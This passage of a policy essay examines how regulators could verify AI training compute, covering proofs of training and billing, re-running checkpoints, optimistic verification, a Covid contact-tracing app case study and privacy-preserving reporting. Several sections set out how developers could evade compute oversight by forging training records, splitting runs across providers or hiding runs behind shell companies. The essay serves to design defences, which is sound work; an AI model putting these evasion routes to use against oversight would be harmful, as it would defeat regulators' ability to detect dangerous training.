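Rounding is another difficulty. AI chips round after each floating-point operation, while existing proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, so the proofs check a slightly different calculation from the one the chip did. The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but over a million training steps it can grow until the proven weights no longer match the real ones. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of proofs that tolerate small errors. Such a proof accepts results within a narrow margin of the exact answer and almost always rejects those outside a wider margin. Designing these proofs is hard because a cheating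 developer can exploit the tolerance at every step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid both problems by proving only a sample of the results, in the chip's own arithmetic. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results. The auditor would later pick random entries, and the developer would prove them correct. If the auditor picks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of all entries is about 10^−20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, and they think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years.

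These are projections for a system that nobody has built, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the part of a training step that calculates how to change each weight) for more than a million weights, which the paper says nobody has demonstrated. That seems to conflict with Kaizen, unless the paper means only proofs of actual floating-point arithmetic.

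### Proving the bill instead of the run

A proof about a provider's billing records would be vastly cheaper. Suppose that each month the provider signs a commitment to the customer's chip-hours *m* of the form

*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*s*,

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and *s* is a random number that hides *m*. Multiplying twelve of these commitments adds the exponents, so the product is a commitment to the year's total. The customer can then prove that the hidden total is below, say, 28 million H100-hours, the least that a 10^26 FLOP run can take. Standard proofs that a hidden number lies within a range are around a kilobyte long and take well under a second to make.

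The regulator would learn that the total is below the limit, but nothing about prices, dates or monthly use. This solves what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem for invoices. The provider could still sign a false figure, and a customer above the limit would have to explain its use another way.

### Re-running part of the training

Developers can also let a verifier repeat part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the best-known version of this approach. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights as checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier then repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results, as in Shavit's later proposal, described earlier. The aim is to make a convincing fake take as much computation as real training.

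The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips add numbers in different orders and the order affects rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Later researchers used this allowance to forge records that passed. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) therefore tries to make cheating unprofitable instead of impossible. Its checks take 6.1% of the training time, and a developer that fakes only part of the run may still pass them.

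*SciCheck* (2026) chooses the segments at random after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints, so the developer cannot prepare only the ones that will be checked. If the Llama run consisted of 12,000 segments of 100 steps, a verifier that repeated 60 of them would need about 155,000 H100-hours, or 1,000 H100s for six and a half days. It would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 5% of the segments, but only a 0.5% chance of catching one that had falsified a single segment. Understating the compute of the whole run would mean falsifying nearly all the segments, so even a few checks would expose it.

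Saving every checkpoint would take about 10 petabytes for the weights alone, at 810 GB each. SciCheck lets the developer delete most checkpoints after each pass through the data. A frontier run goes through most of its data only about once, so the draws would have to happen more often than once per pass.

Privacy is the larger problem. The verifier needs the weights, data and code for each chosen segment, and a checkpoint from the last weeks of training is nearly the finished model. Shavit's neutral cluster would keep the inspector from seeing these files, and a trusted execution environment could do the same. Xia and colleagues describe one such system, which slows training by 11 to 36%.

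### Checking only when someone objects

Optimistic verification accepts the developer's account unless someone challenges it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, designed a version for customers who pay a company to train a model and suspect that it cut corners. It could also settle a dispute between a regulator and a developer:

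1. The developer gives an auditor the data, the program and the random settings it used, and the auditor repeats the whole training run.
2. Each side hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, the structure used earlier for search logs. If the two roots match, the dispute is over.
3. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 4,096 checkpoints, this takes 12 comparisons. A developer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.
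4. A judge repeats only the disputed segment and decides who is right.

The roots match only if the developer and the auditor get identical weights, so Srivastava and colleagues had to remove the rounding differences. Both calculate with extra digits and then round. The developer records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. On three types of Nvidia chip, this method gave identical results for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. It also needed less than a hundredth of the storage that proof-of-learning would need for a low error rate.

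The auditor's cost would be the main obstacle at frontier scale, since estimates for a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's range from $60 million to $120 million. An auditor with that much computing power might well be a competitor, and it would receive everything the developer wants to keep secret.

| Method | What the checker must see | Share of the run that the checker repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Commitments, the limits and the proof | None |
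| Zero-knowledge proof of a bill | The provider's signed commitments and the proof | None |
| Re-running random segments | Weights, data and code for those segments | About 0.5% in the example |
| Optimistic verification | Auditor: all data, code and settings. Judge: the disputed segment | Auditor: all of it. Judge: one segment |

### The run that nobody declared

All of these methods check only the work that the developer has chosen to declare. A proof of training shows that a declared run stayed below the limit, but the regulator wants to know whether any run exceeded it. A developer could provide valid proofs for ten small runs and not disclose a large one.

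To show that no other run took place, the authority has to account for all the computing that the developer could have used:

available chip-hours = proven runs + other declared work + idle time + unexplained time.

Suppose a company has 50,000 H100s for 100 days, or 120 million chip-hours. It proves that one training run used 40 million and shows that its chatbots used another 60 million. The remaining 20 million, at 35% utilization, are enough for a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Power readings might show that the chips were idle during those hours, and signed counters on the chips could establish whether they were, if the counters become reliable.

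Even an account with no gap leaves room for hidden work. If the company says its proven run used the chips at 30% of peak speed when the true figure was 40%, the run took only 30 million chip-hours. The 10 million hidden chip-hours would be enough for another 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Xia and colleagues also point out that a provider can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and the proof of inference will still pass. A developer might similarly declare a large training run that took little real work and use the spare chips for something else.

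A proof does not show when or where a calculation took place, so a company could use last year's run to account for this year's chip-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an outside witness, without which, they warn, a developer could fabricate consistent commitments for "phantom computations". In their design, an auditor installs a network device that records hashes of the traffic between servers during training, though it would not capture traffic inside a server.

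For rented chips, the provider's billing records can serve as the witness, but they cover only its own data centers. Showing that a customer trained nothing large anywhere would require records from every provider and a list of the chips the customer owns.

### True proofs about false inputs

A valid proof can rest on a false input, just as it can with the customer files that an intermediary commits to. A developer could commit to a dataset labeled "licensed books" that contains pirated ones, then correctly prove that it trained on exactly that dataset.

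The remedy here has to address the input itself. The declared run did happen on the declared chips, so a full account of the chips would not help. Publishers could sign the files they license, and the proof could then show that the signatures are valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed data and proving that it flags no more than an agreed share.

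Starting weights need a similar check. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on an undeclared run and commits to the resulting weights as *W*₀, it can spend another 2 × 10^25 on a declared run and truthfully prove that this run stayed below 10^26, although the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The regulator can prevent this by requiring a proof that *W*₀ came from a random-number generator with a public starting value.

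Detection is harder when a developer uses an undeclared model to write training text for a declared one. The text may look like any other data, and every statement about the declared run would be true. Only the account of chips could reveal the undeclared model, and only if it covered the chips that trained that model.

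## What do the Covid exposure-notification apps show?

In 2020, dozens of governments released phone apps that warned people who had been near someone infected with Covid. Most of the apps in Europe and North America ran on a system built by Apple and Google, which kept nearly all the data on users' phones. These apps are the best-known large test of whether people can act on sensitive information that no authority receives.

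### From a daily key to a warning

Several research groups proposed such a system in the spring of 2020. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe the most influential proposal, known as DP-3T. Apple and Google announced a similar system within days of its first release. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), it works as follows:

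1. Each day, the phone picks a random 16-byte number, the daily key.
2. The phone uses the key to encrypt the current time, counted in ten-minute intervals. The result is a random-looking code, which the phone broadcasts by Bluetooth. The code changes about every 15 minutes, so that nobody can track the phone by it.
3. Nearby phones store the codes they receive, along with the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of the distance.
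4. A user who tests positive can choose to upload their daily keys, for example those of the last 14 days. Everyone else's keys stay on their phones.
5. A server combines the uploaded keys into a list, which every phone regularly downloads.
6. Each phone recalculates the 144 codes that belong to each key and looks for them among the codes it has stored. If the signals suggest a long, close contact, the phone warns its owner.

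The phone keeps only its last 14 daily keys. In DP-3T, phones and the server delete all data after 14 days. Matching takes little data or computation. If 10,000 users each uploaded 14 keys in one day, every phone would download a little over 2 megabytes and recalculate about 20 million codes.

The server has the keys of people who tested positive but no record of whom they met. The health authority finds out about a contact only if the person who received the warning gets in touch.

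Troncoso and colleagues offer three versions, and the more private ones require larger downloads. In the version with the smallest download, an infected user uploads one number from which anyone can calculate all the codes the phone has sent since the user became contagious. Someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town could link those codes and reconstruct the user's movements. The most private version uses a separate random number for each code and lets the user leave out codes from chosen periods, such as Friday night. The third uses one key for every few hours. Apple and Google's system resembles the third version but uses one key per day, so an outsider can link a user's codes for at most 24 hours.

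### Britain's first app

Some governments preferred a centralized design, in which the server does the matching.

| | Decentralized (DP-3T, Apple and Google) | Centralized (Singapore's TraceTogether) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the codes | Each phone | The server |
| What an infected user uploads | Keys to the codes their phone sent | The codes their phone received |
| Who finds the contacts | Every phone, for its owner | The server |
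| What the authority can learn | That an unnamed user tested positive | Which users were near the infected person, and when |

Troncoso and colleagues objected that a central server could combine these uploads into a map of who meets whom. Replacing names with codes would not protect people for long, because people in such maps are easy to re-identify. But they acknowledged that centralized designs hide more from other users. In a decentralized system, a skilled user can find out when they were in contact with an infected person and perhaps guess who it was.

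The British health service's digital unit, NHSX, tested a centralized app on the Isle of Wight from May 2020. Privacy campaigners criticized its security and its plans to keep data for up to two decades, according to ITPro's *UK gov abandons contact-tracing app in favour of Apple-Google API*. The government dropped the app in June, mainly because it did not work on iPhones, where Apple restricts Bluetooth for apps that are not open on the screen. In field tests, the NHSX app registered about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones, while Apple and Google's system registered 99% of both, according to Digital Health's *Government abandons contact-tracing app for Apple and Google’s tech* (2020). Apple and Google's system was worse at estimating distance, and the government decided to combine it with its own work on distance estimation.

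Britain therefore got the more private design largely because two companies controlled the phones.

### Estimates for England and Wales

The new app was released in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) estimated its effect up to the end of 2020 in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. It sent about 1.7 million warnings after 560,000 users tested positive, 72% of whom agreed to have their contacts warned. About 6% of the people warned then tested positive, similar to the rate among close contacts found by human tracers.

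Wymant and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many cases the app prevented. In the first, they multiplied the number of warnings by the share of recipients who were infected, then by estimates of how fully those people isolated and how many people they would otherwise have infected, directly or through others. This gave 284,000 prevented cases (range 108,000 to 450,000), or nearly three for each of the roughly 100,000 infected people who were warned.

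The weakest input to this calculation is how fully people isolated, which the app did not record. In one set of British surveys, 11% of people in quarantine said they had properly followed the rules, while other surveys found that more than 80% did. Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmission.

The second method compared neighboring districts that had similar case numbers before the app's release but differed in how many residents used it. The resulting estimate was 594,000 prevented cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. This method also captures indirect effects, such as users keeping their distance to avoid a warning. But the app was more popular in rural and richer areas, and its users may have been more careful anyway. The comparison only partly corrects for such differences.

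Both methods suggest a substantial effect, given that 1.9 million cases were recorded in that period. In *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021), a co-author of the study concludes that the autumn wave would have been 5% to 48% worse without the app. She calls such a wide interval natural in research on data that are private by design.

Better evidence that the app itself made a difference came by accident. At the end of October 2020, an update changed the settings so that each infected user set off 2.9 times as many warnings, and the app's estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

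Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) extended the first method to a full year in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. They estimate that 7 million warnings prevented about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). The ranges again depend heavily on assumptions about behavior. They could not repeat the comparison of districts, partly because people traveled more once restrictions ended and the app did not track location.

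Even basic numbers were uncertain. After an update in December 2020 corrected missing and duplicated records, the number of active users settled at about 13.5 million, well below the earlier figure. Kendall and colleagues estimated that 40 to 55% of infected users agreed to warn their contacts, not 72%.

### Where the apps did little

Results were much weaker in several other countries. *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* covers a test-and-trace program for about 50,000 university students in Leuven between October 2021 and January 2022. The app warned only 4.3% of exposed contacts, on average 1.2 days after the test result, and conventional tracing found ten times as many cases. *The epidemiological impact of digital and manual contact tracing* found that only about 2% of all tests in the Netherlands followed an app warning, although manual tracing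 did little better, at 2 to 5%. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that the app prevented at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most.

Low participation explains much of this. Both people in a contact need the app, so if a quarter of the population uses it and people mix at random, only one contact in sixteen is between two users. The infected user must also get tested and agree to upload the keys.

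Centralized apps had the same problem. Australia's COVIDSafe gave health officials the contact data, but in New South Wales it found only 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed, 0.07% of the total, according to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*. The privacy design is probably not the main reason the apps did little in these countries.

Collecting data centrally made it easier to find out whether an app worked. Norway's first app, released in the spring of 2020, uploaded users' movements and contacts to a central database. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) used data on millions of contacts among 12.5% of the country's adults to measure directly that the technology detected about 80% of contacts. They also estimate that human tracers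 could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts it found. But Norway's data protection authority judged the collection disproportionate, and the health institute stopped it in June 2020.

### What minimization cost, and who decided

The British government had wanted to identify places where infections were concentrated, but Pocket-lint notes that this was no longer possible once the data stayed on the phones. Troncoso and colleagues had deliberately excluded this use, along with epidemiological research, because it would have meant collecting location data. Officials using a phone-based system could see how many warnings went out, but not whether the infections came from restaurants, offices or trains.

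Apple and Google limited governments' choices in this trade-off. They offered their system "if a number of conditions were met", according to the UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* states that the system could not collect location data and that only public health authorities could use it, and only for Covid. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the app in England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload a list of venues where they had checked in.

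Elected governments had reason to resent that their health ministries could not decide what data to collect in an epidemic without the agreement of two American companies, which were not accountable to voters. But the companies' veto also protected users, since no government could add a new purpose to the app by itself.

The apps could still collect a little data. Kendall and colleagues used anonymous daily records that the phones sent to a central server, and Google, Apple and the UK's data protection regulator had approved the design. A compute law could similarly specify in advance the few statistics that officials will need to judge whether it works, such as the number of reports and the share that turned out to be lawful.

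### When the police asked

Singapore's government ran TraceTogether, and in June 2020 a minister said it would use the data only for contact tracing. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) notes that the authorities later announced that the police could access contact-tracing data for criminal investigations. General criminal procedure law already allowed this, and the police had used this power in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

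The promise had depended on a policy, while the design left the data readable. In a centralized system, the authority's server can link a code on a seized phone to a registered user. Under DP-3T, nobody could link the codes on a seized phone to names, except perhaps the codes of people who had tested positive and uploaded their keys.

Germany's Luca app had stronger technical protection. Guests scanned a code when they entered a restaurant, and a central server stored an encrypted record of the visit, which nobody could read unless the restaurant and the local health office both used their keys. In November 2021 a man died after falling as he left a restaurant in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office for the records, the health office had the restaurant release them, and investigators contacted 21 guests. German law prohibited this use, and prosecutors later conceded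 they had no legal basis for it.

Luca's two keys resemble the divided keys proposed earlier for customers' names. Luca's keys protected guests against a thief or a single curious official, but not against two key holders who both wanted to help the police. Adding holders would help only if at least one was willing to refuse, such as a court that demands a legal basis first.

### From phones to compute providers

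A compute provider could match records locally, as the phones did. Providers already do this when they check their customers against a published sanctions list and report only the matches. The same method could find customers who split a run among providers, without a clearing house that receives everyone's totals. Any provider whose customer passed a quarter of the reporting threshold would send that customer's shared code to a server. Every provider would download the list of codes, look for its own customers and report its totals for any it found. A customer could then exceed the threshold unnoticed only by using more than four providers and staying below a quarter of it at each.

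Checking customers against a list of codes would reveal more to compute providers than the apps revealed to their users. A phone finds only a random code, so its owner has to guess whose it was. A provider would know which customer matched and, unless it had put the code on the list itself, would learn that the customer also rents heavily from a competitor.

Automatic deletion also works for compute totals. The apps deleted contact records after 14 days because health authorities judged that a contact mattered for that long. Similarly, how long compute totals are useful depends on the length of a training run and an inquiry. But Troncoso and colleagues also expected their system to dismantle itself, since people would stop using the app when the epidemic ended. Compute oversight has no such end, so a legislature would have to set an expiry date and vote to renew it.

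The apps' strongest protection was that the health authority did not need to know who had been exposed, because the warning went to the person who could act on it by staying at home. When a customer crosses a compute threshold, the customer usually knows already, and the regulator has to act. The provider therefore has to disclose at least a code, and in some cases the customer's name later.

An exposure-notification app can miss most contacts and still be worthwhile, because there are millions of contacts and every infection it prevents counts. A regulator looking for one illegal run among a few dozen large customers gets no partial benefit if it misses that run. Participation of 28% was enough to prevent many infections, but it would be useless for finding a company that is trying to avoid detection.

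Most of the apps' users had reasons to take part, such as protecting their families, and convenience helped too. The number of active users in England and Wales rose to 18 million after the app became an easy way to register at venues that required visitors' details. A company hiding a training run benefits from not taking part, so the duty to report has to fall on its provider. In designing DP-3T, Troncoso and colleagues assumed that infected users would act responsibly, and accepted that anyone could avoid warning their contacts by switching off Bluetooth or not uploading their keys. They considered it a privacy advantage that users could leave a period such as Friday night out of their uploads. The same option in a compute report would let a customer leave out the weeks of an illegal run.

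## Does collecting less make evasion easier?

A customer that can omit some weeks from its records can hide a training run in those weeks, and most of the designs described so far omit some information on purpose. Investigators often find evasion by linking records that look harmless separately, such as records showing two customers paying from the same bank account, three subsidiaries with one parent, or a company that stops renting from one provider in March and starts with another in April. Data minimization removes many of these links. Thresholds exclude smaller customers, deletion rules erase older records, and codes replace the names and addresses that an investigator would compare. Because the rules are public, a company that wants to hide a run can plan it around the gaps in the records. On this view, minimization makes evasion easier while giving honest customers only a little privacy.

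### Structuring

Structuring, a term from banking, means splitting an activity into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. Egan and Heim describe how bank customers responded to the $10,000 cash-reporting rule by spreading transactions over several accounts or days. After the Bank of Boston penalty in 1985, evasion increased along with the number of reports. Congress later made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even for people who earned the money honestly.

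Prosecutors can prove this crime only because banks keep records of transactions below $10,000. A ban on structuring in a compute law would need similar records of smaller rentals. A developer may also have good reasons to use several providers, such as price or a shortage of chips, so a court would need evidence of the developer's purpose. That evidence would more likely come from the developer's emails than from a provider's usage records.

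Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three forms of compute structuring: running the parts of a training run one after another with different accounts or providers, running them at the same time, and disguising training as other work. They regard running the parts one after another as the most straightforward and affordable, since the work hardly changes. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), running them at the same time would probably be difficult to detect unless providers share information, but it is unclear how likely anyone is to try it. No confirmed case of a structured training run appears to be public.

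### Rented chips and changed names

The public cases of Chinese companies using American chips abroad mostly involve rentals that were legal at the time. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

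A reporting threshold can miss a rental as large as INF Tech's. At 35% utilization and about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, INF Tech's chips would do roughly 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A provider that reported customers above 10^26 FLOP in any twelve months would never have reported INF Tech, although the rental is nearly seven times the capacity threshold in the November 2026 rule. The chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two months, so Tan seems to go too far in playing down the case on the grounds that training a new frontier model would take orders of magnitude more chips.

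The US government had little information of its own about such rentals. In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. In August, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Ownership can be hard to see even when the customer is in California. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* relays a CBS News report on two such companies. One had the same name as its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed it after the US government blocklisted Inspur-related firms in March 2023. In roughly the two years after April 2024, it reportedly sent at least $5.6 billion worth of chips to two companies in Malaysia.

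A check of current names against the blocklist would probably miss a company that had changed its name. A pseudonym computed from the company's Legal Entity Identifier can link its records better than a name does, because the identifier stays the same when the name changes. But the pseudonym would not show that the company had a Chinese parent, so somebody would still have to investigate its ownership.

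### Three providers, one customer

Suppose one customer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP at provider A, 4 × 10^25 at provider B and 3 × 10^25 at provider C within twelve months. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but no provider reports the customer because each figure is far below the 10^26 threshold. The internal warnings that Egan and Heim suggest at 50% and 80% of the threshold would not go off either. A regulator with full records could find the total by adding three entries under the same name.

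With a common pseudonym, the shared customer code described earlier, a clearing house can do the same addition without knowing the customer's name. If each provider reports a customer's total once it passes a lower collection level, say 10^25, the clearing house can add 4, 4 and 3 and alert the regulator. However, it still sees how much the customer uses at each provider.

The collection level determines how many smaller customers enter the coded file. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging workloads from 10^24 FLOP, because many small parts can add up to a large run. About 90 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in a year at 35% utilization. But most of this detail can stay with each provider, which can add up a customer's accounts itself. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. A customer that spreads 10^26 FLOP over nine providers must exceed 10^25 FLOP at one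 or more of them. Under the code-matching scheme proposed earlier, that provider's report would bring in the totals from the other eight, however small.

A secure sum goes further and hides the individual totals from everyone but the provider that measured them. Each provider splits its figure into random parts, using a simpler form of the secret sharing described earlier for customers' names, and sends them to three separate offices. In this example, the unit is 10^25 FLOP and the arithmetic uses only the remainder after division by 100.

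| Provider | Its figure | Part for the audit office | Part for the industry body | Part for a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 61 | 17 | 26 |
| B | 4 | 35 | 90 | 79 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 52 | 39 |
| Sum of the parts (remainder) | | 8 | 59 | 44 |

Provider A's parts add up to 104, which becomes 4 after subtracting 100. Someone who sees only two of the parts learns nothing about A's figure, since the third could be any number. Each office adds up its own column, and the three results give 8 + 59 + 44 = 111. Subtracting 100 leaves 11, so the total is 11 × 10^25 FLOP.

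If the offices published the 11, provider A could subtract its own 4 and learn that the customer uses 7 elsewhere. So the offices keep calculating with the parts instead of combining their results. They test whether the hidden total is at least 10 and reveal only "yes" or "no". The court-order system described earlier needed up to tens of minutes for such comparisons, which would be fast enough for a monthly check. The regulator would learn that the customer behind one code had reached the threshold, but not the exact total or how it was divided.

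Both methods depend on several conditions:

- Every provider must take part. Without provider C, the total is 8 and nobody raises an alarm.
- Providers must calculate FLOP in the same way. If all three assumed utilization a tenth too low, the total would come to 9.9.
- Providers must enter honest figures. An auditor could compare a sample with their invoices.
- Providers must verify ownership. If the customer rents through three subsidiaries and nobody identifies their parent, they get three codes, and the figures never meet.

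A secure sum should also reduce the antitrust problem, because competitors never see one another's customer figures. Egan and Heim are hopeful about information sharing more generally, noting that the US antitrust agencies have said a well-designed exchange of cyber-threat information would be unlikely to raise concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. This would reveal to each provider which customers it shares with a rival, which a secure sum need not do.

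A customer's total compute use doesn't show what the compute was used for. Seferis and Fist propose that each provider first sort workloads into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training", using size, speed and the traffic between machines. They argue that rough sorting is enough because a customer disguising a workload can add fake activity but cannot remove the real computation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the method fails if customers can disguise training as another workload. Counting all chip-hours avoids this weakness but raises more alarms about companies that only run chatbots.

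### Which evasion each design could still catch

Nobody has tested these designs against real evaders, so the entries below follow from how each design works.

| Design | Run split among providers | Run stretched over years | Companies with a hidden common owner | Chips that nobody declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records sent to the authority | Yes, among the providers covered | Yes | Sometimes, through shared addresses or payments | No |
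| Reports above a threshold only | No, if each part stays below it | Only within the look-back window | No, if each company stays below it | No |
| Common pseudonym or secure sum | Yes, among the providers covered | Only within the look-back window | No | No |
| Published statistics | No | No | No | Sometimes, as a gap between two totals |
| Full records deleted after 18 months | Yes, among the providers covered | Only the last 18 months | Sometimes, if somebody looks in time | No |
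| Clearing house that reads customer files | Yes, among its members | For as long as it keeps the files | Sometimes | No |
| Signed usage counts from chips | Only if somebody adds them up by customer | Yes, if the counters keep running | No | Sometimes, if registered chips stop reporting |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a bill | Only if it covers every provider's bills | Only the period it covers | No | No |

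The loss from short records is smaller than it looks. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. They regard a run of three years or more as effectively harmless, because today's leading models will have been surpassed by then. That is reasonable for a laboratory competing at the frontier, but less reassuring if the regulator worries about a fixed capability, such as helping with a biological weapon, which remains dangerous even when better models exist.

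The larger loss is in detecting hidden owners. An investigator with full files might notice that two supposedly unrelated companies have the same telephone number, pay from the same account or employ the same engineer. If providers share only codes and totals, these clues disappear unless both companies rent from the same provider. Providers could restore some of them by coding a few more details, such as the bank account used to pay the bill, and letting the clearing house look for matches. But this would catch only exact matches, and each added detail would make the customer easier to re-identify.

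### Full records fail too

Defenders of minimization can reply that collecting full records would not catch many evaders either. False identities are the clearest example, because a complete file on a shell company describes that company, not its real owner. The United States planned to address this with a register of companies' real owners, which Egan and Heim expected to help from January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register would not reveal who owns the two Californian firms.

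A larger file also produces more false alarms. Suppose providers serve 2,000 companies, of which two are evading the rules. A screening test flags 90% of evaders and, by mistake, 5% of everyone else, the same error rate as the workload classifiers described earlier. With full records on all 2,000 companies, the test flags

0.90 × 2 = 1.8 evaders and 0.05 × 1,998 ≈ 100 honest companies,

so fewer than 2% of the flagged companies are evaders. If the office can investigate 20 companies a year and picks them at random from those flagged, it will find about 0.35 evaders a year, or one every three years.

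Now suppose the file contains only the 60 largest customers, including both evaders. On average, the test flags 1.8 evaders and about three honest companies. The office can investigate them all and will usually find at least one evader. If one evader has hidden below the collection level, the office will still find 0.9 on average, more than with the full file. If both have hidden there, it will find neither, and the full file would have been better.

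The result also depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest companies, the full file would produce about ten false alarms. The office could then investigate every case and would also catch evaders below the collection level. Officials can do better than random selection by investigating the most suspicious cases first. Fuller records are therefore most useful to an office with an accurate test and enough staff.

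Banking shows what happens without them. Egan and Heim report that the 2024 US budget funded 350 staff at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury unit that receives banks' reports. It receives around 20 million cash reports a year, about 57,000 per employee. Searches for structuring have also harmed honest people. The Internal Revenue Service used to seize money from small businesses because their deposits stayed just below $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's tax inspector general found that most of the seizures it sampled involved money from legal sources.

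Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, so few honest companies should be just below it. A customer at 90% of the threshold would therefore stand out more than a shop depositing $9,000 does. Growth could weaken this advantage, since more companies will pass through that range each year.

Customers can also move abroad to avoid reporting. Egan and Heim warn that a strict American scheme could push the customers who value privacy most towards countries with fewer rules. Tan thinks Chinese companies already prefer data centers in third countries, most likely because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. He adds that the cost of vetting customers may lead foreign data centers to choose Chinese chips, over which BIS has much less control.

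This argument is weaker than it seems, because an evader would look for the least supervised provider under either scheme. Honest customers care more about the privacy of the records. If they leave, though, they take their business to providers that report nothing, which can then build clusters large enough for an evader to use. Nobody has measured how many customers a full-records scheme would drive away.

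### Detection without customer data

Some evidence of a hidden run comes from outside customer files. A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and when ownership changes. It names cloud companies and data centers, but it need not list their customers. Regulators could use it to check that every large provider takes part in a secure sum, which is the first condition in the example above.

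Power and satellite data help detect undeclared sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers the largest data centers too big to hide from anyone who monitors the power grid and satellite images. But these data don't reveal a customer who quietly rents compute at a known data center.

Whistleblowers can help in both cases, because training a large model takes many people. If 50 employees know about an illegal run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Egan and Heim suggest paying for such reports, as the United States does for money laundering, where a successful whistleblower receives 10 to 30% of the penalty. In the earlier example of a $320 million fine for ignoring a front company, the reward would be at least $32 million. Employees who hold company shares or fear for their visas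 may still stay silent, and rewards attract false reports.

Splitting a run across more sites makes it easier to find through random inspections. Suppose a country has 400 registered sites and a developer hides a run in 20 of them. Inspectors who visit 55 sites at random have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. If the run occupied only two sites, they would have to visit about 310 for the same chance. This assumes that inspectors recognize the run, which may require the signed readings or weight snapshots described earlier. Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks on customers, which are practical because so few companies rent compute on this scale.

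Inspections would not reach unregistered sites. Rahman's modeling suggests that a developer willing to pay extra could train models above the existing thresholds on many small sites, each below the size at which proposed rules would require registration. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller experiments and is least certain for the largest runs. Full customer records would miss this training just as minimized ones would, because a developer using its own chips would not appear in either. Rahman argues that chip registries, whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make such operations detectable again.

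Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI through a treaty. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that anyone running such an operation would be highly unlikely to keep it secret under that treaty, which would allow inspections at random and on suspicion. MIRI has a stake in that conclusion, because a treaty that nobody could verify would be hard to defend. The argument relies on an inspector at one site finding evidence that leads to the others. For rented sites, that evidence could come from the provider's recent records on a single customer. An order to preserve data could secure those records without the provider keeping permanent records on every other customer.
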